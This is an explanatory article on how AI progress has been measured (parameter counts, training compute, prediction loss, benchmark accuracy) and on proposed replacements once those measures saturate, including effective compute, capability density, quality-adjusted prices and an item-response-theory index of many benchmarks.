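# Whether tracking AI capability growth will need a new metric once the standard measures saturate

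## What AI progress has been measured by, and how those measures ran out

Researchers chart progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with two kinds of measure. Some describe what goes into a system, chiefly its size and the amount of computation used to build it. Others describe how well the system performs, either at predicting text or at answering questions on a standard test, called a benchmark. For some years these measures moved together, so it made little difference which one a chart showed. They no longer move together, and there is no obvious choice of measure for plotting AI progress as one long curve.

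Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Training sets the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Loss is the model's average error at predicting the next token. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions the model answers correctly.

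As a rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Parameters

Parameter counts became the common yardstick for good reason. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow 5.5-fold and the training text only 1.8-fold. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. While they did so, the parameter count was a fair stand-in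 for everything else.

The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. All three methods indicated that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times larger. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed training schedule for all their models, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

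Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the claim at large scale by using the compute budget of an existing model, Gopher, to train a model a quarter of the size on over four times as much text. The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on nearly every test. They acknowledge that they compared only two large runs and had no tests at intermediate scales. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have replicated the equal-proportions result, though better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

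| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

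The last two rows show a problem with using parameter counts to measure progress. Meta's Llama 3 70B is the same size as Chinchilla but took more than ten times the compute to train, based on the token count in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models far past the 20-token ratio because small models cost less to run. A parameter count therefore partly reflects a decision about running costs.

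Around the same time, some developers stopped publishing parameter counts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing theirs for several of their most resource-intensive models. The reported counts probably understate real growth, since they cover only the developers who still disclose them. Even complete counts would be hard to interpret as a measure of capability. The same survey reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

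### Training compute

Compute remained a useful measure after the Chinchilla finding because it reflects both model size and the amount of training text. Outsiders can also estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the main public database of AI models, does so from hardware specifications and usage, or by calculating the number of operations from the model's design and training data.

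Where neither is possible, Epoch can infer a model's compute from its benchmark performance, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. An estimate made this way cannot serve as independent evidence that compute explains benchmark performance. Better disclosure would help, but even developers who release their models' weights disclose little about compute. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 releases with public weights and found that two met their criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run. Some of the others gave partial figures, such as hours of chip time.

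GPT-5, released in August 2025, posed a larger problem for training compute as a measure of progress. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on that path, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

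Epoch bases its explanation on the two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), and developers then shape it further (post-training), for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. "Reasoning" techniques then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and its size depends on the benchmark.

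GPT-5 was not the only exception. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. The best models were no longer the ones trained with the most compute.

Compute may still predict results as long as the method stays the same. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a line through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, so the method barely changed between them. Extrapolated to GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, the line predicts about the performance that GPT-4.5 showed, or slightly less. But methods change over a decade, and a long-run measure has to account for that. One proposal is effective compute, which multiplies compute by the gains from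 better methods and data.

It is also unclear which compute to count. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. And if a large model generates training material for a small one, the compute used to train the large model should arguably count toward the small one's total. Epoch expected the decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, but a return to growth would not settle what to count.

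### Prediction loss

Loss is the closest thing the field has to a laboratory measurement. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39.

Hoffmann and colleagues model the result as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

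where the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third the penalty for limited training. Both shrink as N and D grow. E does not. It stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, since no reader, however good, can know every next word in advance. Loss therefore falls toward a floor, and progress on this measure has to slow down.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the exponents are small in many experiments, so large increases in compute reduce loss only modestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 2.0, the current loss is 3.0, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining excess over the floor. The loss then runs 3.00, 2.80, 2.64, 2.51, and on a chart progress appears to be slowing.

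But small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do. On one standard body of text Gopher's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was 7.75, and Chinchilla's was 7.16. In loss that is a drop of about 4%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the same change of model brought accuracy from 60.0% to 67.6%. (Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla saw four times as much text and may have met some of the test passages in training, so the true difference in loss could be smaller still.)

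Loss is predictable, but it is hard to say how capable a model with a given loss will be. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and also had success predicting pass rates on many programming problems. But it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own code, which outsiders cannot use to compare the model with a rival. Loss on ordinary text also may not reflect improvements from post-training, which has produced a good part of the progress since 2024.

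### Benchmark accuracy

Test scores measure something nearer to what people care about. Their weakness is that they stop at 100%, and in practice somewhat sooner.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing earns 25%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces its history: GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. In March 2022 Chinchilla scored 67.6%, already above the 63.4% that a panel of 73 forecasters had expected for June 2023. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%. Differences that small could be noise, and companies have largely stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately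 score much above 93%.

The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 looks larger or smaller depending on how the same two scores are compared. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points. The share of wrong answers fell from 13.6% to 9.8%, a drop of more than a quarter. If we exclude the faulty questions and assume that both models were marked wrong on all of them, avoidable errors fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, a drop of more than half.

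FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated much faster, although Epoch AI built it to last. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 research-level problems from professional mathematicians, which can take experts weeks to solve. When Epoch wrote that, GPT-5 Pro had just set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of its nearest rival. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98% for that model and describes the tier as saturated.

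The earliest and latest scores in that history come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores, and in June 2026 Epoch replaced the set with a corrected version. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the new version has 43 problems, two of them public. Scores use only the 41 private problems, so 40 correct answers give a score of 98%.

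OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old set, with their solutions. The one available check does not suggest that the access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that is not statistically significant in a set this small. Corrections alone do not plausibly account for a rise from 13% to 98%, though they may have affected the exact shape of the curve in between.

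Models can saturate a test and still have room to improve at the ability it measures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra 68 mathematical problems that nobody had yet solved, and it scored 3%.

The usual response is to write a harder test, such as ARC-AGI or SWE-bench. This makes it possible to tell models apart again, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so they can't form a long-term trend line. A score of 13% on Tier 4 may well reflect more mathematical ability than 90% on MMLU, but the percentages don't show how much more.

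### What "saturation" can mean

People call all of these measures saturated, but they do not always mean the same thing. Strictly, a test is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measures this by the spread of scores among models of the same period, and counts a benchmark as saturated when the spread approaches zero. MMLU and Tier 4 are saturated in this sense.

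A measure can saturate while the inputs to AI progress keep growing. Reported parameter counts appear to have stopped growing, though missing reports may be the cause. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity, by contrast, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

A third claim is that an input no longer predicts the output, as happened with training compute around GPT-5. The input can keep growing for years after it stops being predictive.

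Confusing a saturated test with an input that has lost its predictive power leads to bad inferences. Neither a saturated test nor a smaller training run is evidence that models have stopped improving or that additional compute has become useless, respectively. A saturated test can no longer detect improvement and needs harder questions, while an input that no longer predicts well needs to be adjusted or replaced with a direct measure of the output.

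### Curves, axes and scales

Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, score = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the test. If a series of models starts three units below the test's difficulty and gains one unit of ability a year, its yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. These scores look like a slow start, a breakthrough and then a plateau, even though ability rose steadily throughout. Krakauer fitted a logistic curve to the record MMLU scores over time and found that it levels off at 94%, close to the ceiling that faulty questions impose. The fit uses only seven points and is only slightly better than a straight line, so this agreement is merely suggestive.

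Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Its doubling time is then constant, and is the usual way to state its speed. Computing capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year doubles about every seven months. On an ordinary axis, such growth looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so 1 to 10 takes as much room as 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. Lee reminds his readers of this when discussing the best-known chart in the field, which plots the length of task that AI systems can complete. A language model's excess loss also forms a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic, although the plain loss curve flattens out.

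The conclusions we can draw from these charts depend on the type of scale each one uses. An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same as the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, 10 °C and 20 °C are about 283 and 293, a difference of under 4%.

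Accuracy is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but as a measure of ability it is safe to treat only as an ordinal scale. A model that moves from 10% to 20% on a test gets twice as many questions right, but it is not necessarily twice as able, because the additional questions may be barely harder than the first ones or much harder. The zero point is also doubtful. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU is about twice GPT-3's 43.9%, but more than three times as high after the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores.

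### What a replacement has to do

A person who asks for a new metric may want a curve that keeps rising exponentially or a number that tracks capability faithfully. These are separate demands, and the first makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. For example, yearly readings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 double each year. If the scale's zero is arbitrary, the same readings could be written as 101, 102, 104 and 108, which do not double. If the scale gives only order, they could be written as 1, 2, 3 and 4, which do not accelerate either.

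Whether AI capability grows exponentially is thus something to find out once there is a scale on which the question has an answer. Exponential growth is a poor requirement for a metric, since anyone can meet it by choosing a convenient scale. The usual argument for requiring it is that a steady exponential is easy to extrapolate, but forecasting needs only a regular trend, which doesn't have to be exponential. OpenAI, for example, extrapolated GPT-4's loss across a factor of ten thousand in compute, using a curve that flattens toward a floor.

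Tracking capability faithfully is harder because more capable systems have to score higher, with room left at the top, and a given score has to mean the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2020. Measuring speed or acceleration also requires equal steps on the scale to stand for equal amounts of something that can be named. Compute and money at least have a true zero and a fixed unit, which is one reason people keep going back to them.

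## The case for counting resources, adjusted for efficiency and price

One response to these failures is to keep counting inputs but adjust the count for efficiency. Training compute stopped predicting performance around GPT-5 because developers had learned to get more out of each operation. If researchers can measure that gain, they can multiply compute by it. The adjusted measure would keep its true zero and fixed unit, however many benchmarks saturate.

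### The precedent from computing

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that manufacturers were fitting about twice as many components onto a chip each year, and he expected the trend to continue. This became Moore's law, which held for more than 50 years according to The Indian Express, although people now associate it with doubling every two years.

Few computer users cared about component density for its own sake. For decades it rose with clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, so a denser chip also ran existing programs faster. In the mid-2000s clock speeds stalled, largely because faster chips produced too much heat, and progress in computing appeared to stop on a chart of clock speed. But component counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra components to put several processors on one chip.

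The inventor Ray Kurzweil had instead charted the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. This let him plot electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits on a single exponential curve across the twentieth century. He could compare these technologies because the measure means the same thing for a relay machine as for a chip.

But the curve doesn't show that, after the stall, the additional calculations came mostly from doing many at once, which did little for programs that have to take their steps in order. For those programs, progress slowed even as calculations per dollar kept rising.

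Researchers who correct AI compute for efficiency do something similar. But while Kurzweil could count calculations directly, these researchers have to estimate how much a calculation achieves in training, because nobody can count that directly.

### Effective compute

The training compute that goes into effective compute depends on how much a developer spends and how many operations each dollar buys. Together with the gain from better methods, that makes three factors:

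effective compute = spending × hardware efficiency × algorithmic gain

Effective compute is still measured in FLOP. A model with an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP performs as well as a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train with the methods of some reference year.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the growth of effective compute as a product of annual factors. Published estimates can illustrate the calculation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, use a figure of 30% a year for the fall in hardware costs at fixed performance, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year. Spending would then have grown about 2.9-fold a year, since 1.4 × 2.9 is roughly 4.1. If methods also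 improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.1 × 3, or about 12-fold. It then doubles in a little over three months, while improvement in methods, the fastest-growing of the three factors, would take more than seven months to double it alone.

Separating the factors shows how much of the growth depends on rising budgets. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a developer with a constant budget still benefits from better hardware and from whatever methods become common knowledge. In this example, that developer's effective compute grows about 4.3-fold a year. The rest of the 12-fold growth comes from increased spending and stops when budgets stop growing. Kurzweil's series excludes spending growth because it is measured per dollar.

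Effective compute can also account for GPT-5. Raw compute fell, but the adjusted count can keep rising because it includes the saving in Epoch AI's illustration as a roughly tenfold algorithmic gain.

### How fast methods improve

The most direct way to measure an algorithmic gain is to see how little compute it now takes to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They re-implemented later models and found that the compute needed to equal AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model instead and estimated a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from under four months to more than 25.

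The usual starting point for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard bodies of text. They then took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which predicts loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and replaced those numbers with "effective" ones that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The growth rates that best fit the data give the rate of algorithmic progress. In their preferred statistical model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

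Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply that better methods were equivalent to 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. They are cautious about this total because they never observed a saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also excluded everything developers do to a model after pre-training, the source of much of the later progress.

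A newer estimate uses benchmark results, which do reflect post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a capability score C fitted to results on many benchmarks, and assume that

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the improvement that more compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because within a family the method stays the same and only the compute changes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

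The range around this figure runs from 1-fold to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent, so halving k squares the answer for a given Δb. The first two Llama families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies about 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also get about ninefold if they follow the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable models. Epoch AI's plain-language account of the work gives only the sixfold figure.

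This uncertainty compounds quickly. The table keeps the growth of physical compute at 4.1-fold a year and changes only the algorithmic gain.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-fold (no gain) | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months | 1,200-fold |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 3.3 months | 280,000-fold |
| 6-fold | 25-fold | 2.6 months | 9 million-fold |
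| 50-fold | 205-fold | 1.6 months | 360 billion-fold |

All four rows are exponential because the formula assumes constant yearly factors, so their agreement about the curve's shape is not evidence for that shape. The rate has to come from the data, which so far leave it very uncertain.

Multiplying the factors at all is also a problem, because some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, many of the measured efficiency gains may be a consequence of growing compute rather than of a long series of inventions. Suppose a new method halves the compute for a small run and cuts it by nine-tenths for a large one. If two developers adopt it on the same day, one for a small run and one for a large run, they get twofold and tenfold gains, so there is no single algorithmic gain for that year. If budgets stopped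 growing, measured algorithmic progress would slow as well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues raised the related worry that some older designs are more efficient than the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) when the models are small.

Even an exact figure for effective compute would not show how much better the models had become. Fogelson and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times more training compute. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the same progress can appear as an input that doubles every three months or as an error rate that halves about every 21 months.

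### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies the same correction to parameter counts. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

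To find the reference size, the researchers trained a series of small models and fitted a curve for how the error on test answers falls as models grow. They used existing models to help fit a second curve, which relates that error to benchmark scores. Together, the curves convert a benchmark score into the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach it. A model's density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew roughly 12-fold a year. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched or beat it with 35% of the parameters.

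Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models. The largest model they trained for the first curve had about 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective sizes of most well-known models are extrapolations.

A later test suggests that the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the founding year of a minor institution. A model can't work out such facts from other knowledge, so it has to store them, and storage takes parameters. Li compared 100 open models with known release dates. If the densing law applied to this kind of knowledge, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 0.0129 a month (on a scale from 0 to 1). The estimated rise was 0.0013, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

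Li, of Pine AI, accepts the densing law for reasoning and similar skills. The questions were also chosen to be hard to compress, so the result does not contradict Xiao and colleagues on the benchmarks they used. But capability per parameter has no single growth rate, since it has grown very quickly for some abilities and hardly at all for at least one other.

### The price of a fixed capability

Prices avoid some of these difficulties. Sellers post them publicly, so nobody has to guess at the details of an undisclosed training run. A price also reflects the cost of running a model, which effective training compute doesn't measure. But prices also depend on profit margins and competition.

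Most studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score over time. The results vary widely. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price per token fell by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the score.

Price per token can mislead because reasoning models produce many more tokens per answer. A model that charges half as much per token but uses ten times as many costs five times as much to use. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price at the time, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and 11.7-fold on a set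 of competition mathematics problems. It fell about 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but with only 13 data points they could not rule out that the cost had stayed the same or risen.

They also tried to isolate the contribution of better methods. They used the price trend for open models because anyone can host one, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. After dividing out the falling cost of hardware, they were left with a price decline of about threefold a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate for training, though it applies to running models.

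In their data, the price of a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, but the cost of running the best available model rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. GPQA-Diamond scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

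Zhu's index covers the whole market rather than only its cheapest models. It adjusts for quality much as statisticians do when they measure computer prices. A regression relates each model's posted price to a capability score fitted to benchmark results, and the index tracks the monthly change in price at a constant level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

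The decline was also uneven. Half of it occurred in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026.

| Study | What the study prices | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | From 2023 or earlier | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5- to 10-fold |
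| Zhu | Tokens across the market, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold |

These studies cover different periods and different parts of the market, so they can't all be estimates of one underlying rate. Even when Zhu follows only the cheapest of the more capable models, the price falls no more than about 2.3-fold a year. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task, which is probably closer to what buyers care about, had fallen, since every interval included zero. But the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to earlier months, so Zhu says the data cannot test Emberson and Roodman's separate estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

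### Does the count presuppose a measure of capability?

The main objection to this approach is that it still depends on measuring capability, because an efficiency gain means getting the same capability from fewer resources. In the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, b is the part of a model's score that its compute doesn't explain. If a developer trains a model on leaked test questions, its score and b both rise, and the estimate counts this as an improvement in methods. Saturation also affects these estimates. When every new model scores 90% on a test, the test can show that reaching 90% takes fewer resources than before, but it can't show whether the best models are improving.

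Zhu's work suggests how large the problem can be. Six of the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together showed signs consistent with leaked questions. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998. Yet under one standard correction for measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank from about 53% to about 30%. The index depends on the distances between models, which were not secure even though the ranking was.

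Reasoning models also complicate the measurement, because the same model can perform at many levels depending on how much computation it uses to answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues treat a model's different reasoning levels as separate models. This makes sense for prices but doesn't work for effective training compute, because every setting shares one training run. Fogelson and colleagues note that researchers still lack a law that covers training and inference compute together.

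Defenders of resource counts can reply that they don't need a full scale of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues observe that estimating algorithmic progress does not require an intuitive reading of their scores. A direct comparison requires even less. Suppose it costs $100 to reach 70% on a test one year and $10 the next. The price has fallen tenfold, and this stays true if we relabel 70% as "level 7" or square every score, because the two models still tie. An ordinal scale is enough to establish the tie, and the ratio is calculated from the prices.

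The reply works well for comparisons like the one with AlexNet. It works less well for the sixfold estimate, which relies on a linear relationship between the capability score and the logarithm of compute. Changing the score's unit or zero point would not affect that estimate, but stretching one part of the scale would, so the estimate needs an interval scale.

A comparison at a fixed score also requires an earlier model that reached that score, and none exists for the newest capabilities. Researchers can build a longer series by linking comparisons at successively higher scores, but the rates differ too much for one to stand in for another. On GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band of scores and 31-fold in the highest. A single long-run rate requires weighting the bands, and the price data don't determine the weights.

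## The case for combining many benchmarks into one index

Counting resources requires judging whether two models are equally capable, and a saturated test can't show this for the newest models. But researchers can still use a saturated test by combining it with harder ones. MMLU still separates GPT-3 from GPT-4, even though it no longer separates the best models. If several models have taken both MMLU and a harder test, their scores show how much harder the second test is. Researchers can then place every model that took either test on the same scale.

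Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show a long-run trend. It launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks and called it "saturation-proof" because the index can compare models even as individual benchmarks saturate.

### Item response theory

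The statistical method comes from educational testing. If two pupils sit different exams, their marks alone don't show who is better, because 60% on a hard exam may take more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory is a family of models that estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from all the results. Ability is a latent capability, meaning that it is inferred from the scores and not observed directly. Each question also has a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.

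*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) applies the theory to individual tasks, with 26 AI systems in place of the pupils and 228 software tasks in place of the questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, sets out the approach behind the ECI. It instead treats each benchmark as one question and uses each model's average score on it. This loses detail, but many benchmarks have no question-level results available. Using average scores lets the paper cover more benchmarks, and a longer period, than earlier applications of the theory to language models.

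### The equation

Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve as before, applied to x = α_b(C_m − D_b). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The slope α_b, the benchmark's discrimination, is high if the questions are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to very hard. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3.

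We convert scores to capabilities by inverting the curve, using x = ln(score/(1 − score)). A score of 88% gives x = 2, and a score of 27% gives x = −1. Two models with these scores on the same benchmark are three units of capability apart if the slope is 1, but only one and a half if the slope is 2, so we need to know the slope to calculate the distance from the scores.

Overlap between benchmarks is what makes the slopes and difficulties possible to estimate. Here is an invented case with two tests, both of slope 1:

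| Model | Capability | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | −1 | 27% | not taken |
| X | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Y | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| Z | 5 | not taken | 73% |

Models W and Z never took the same test, but we can tell that they are six units apart because X and Y took both tests. X and Y are one unit apart on the old test, and their scores on the new test also differ by one unit of x, so the new test has a slope of 1. X's score of 12% on the new test is two units below the halfway point, so the new test's difficulty is 4.

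If only X had taken both tests, the slope would be unknown. A slope of 2 would fit X's score equally well, but it would put the new test's difficulty at 3 and Z's capability at 3.5 instead of 5. If no model had taken both tests, there would be no link between them.

GPT-5 mini is one model that links an easier benchmark to a harder one. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, so it falls within the useful range of both.

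### Fitting the index

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusted these values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation usually takes a few seconds.

Benchmark scores alone don't fully determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

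The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the roughly linear rise in the best models' scores over time was a finding rather than an assumption of the equation.

### The index over time

On the original scale GPT-5 scored about 2.7. Epoch AI later rescaled the index for public use, and GPT-5 now scores 150.

| Model | Release | Original scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 125.8 |
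| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 142.67 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 147.06 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the original scale and 19% higher on the ECI. Neither percentage means anything, since both depend on where Epoch put the zero. Comparisons between gaps change much less from one scale to the other. For example, o3 is 87% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the original scale and 88% on the ECI. The index is thus meant to be an interval scale, though it is disputed whether its equal steps represent equal amounts of anything real.

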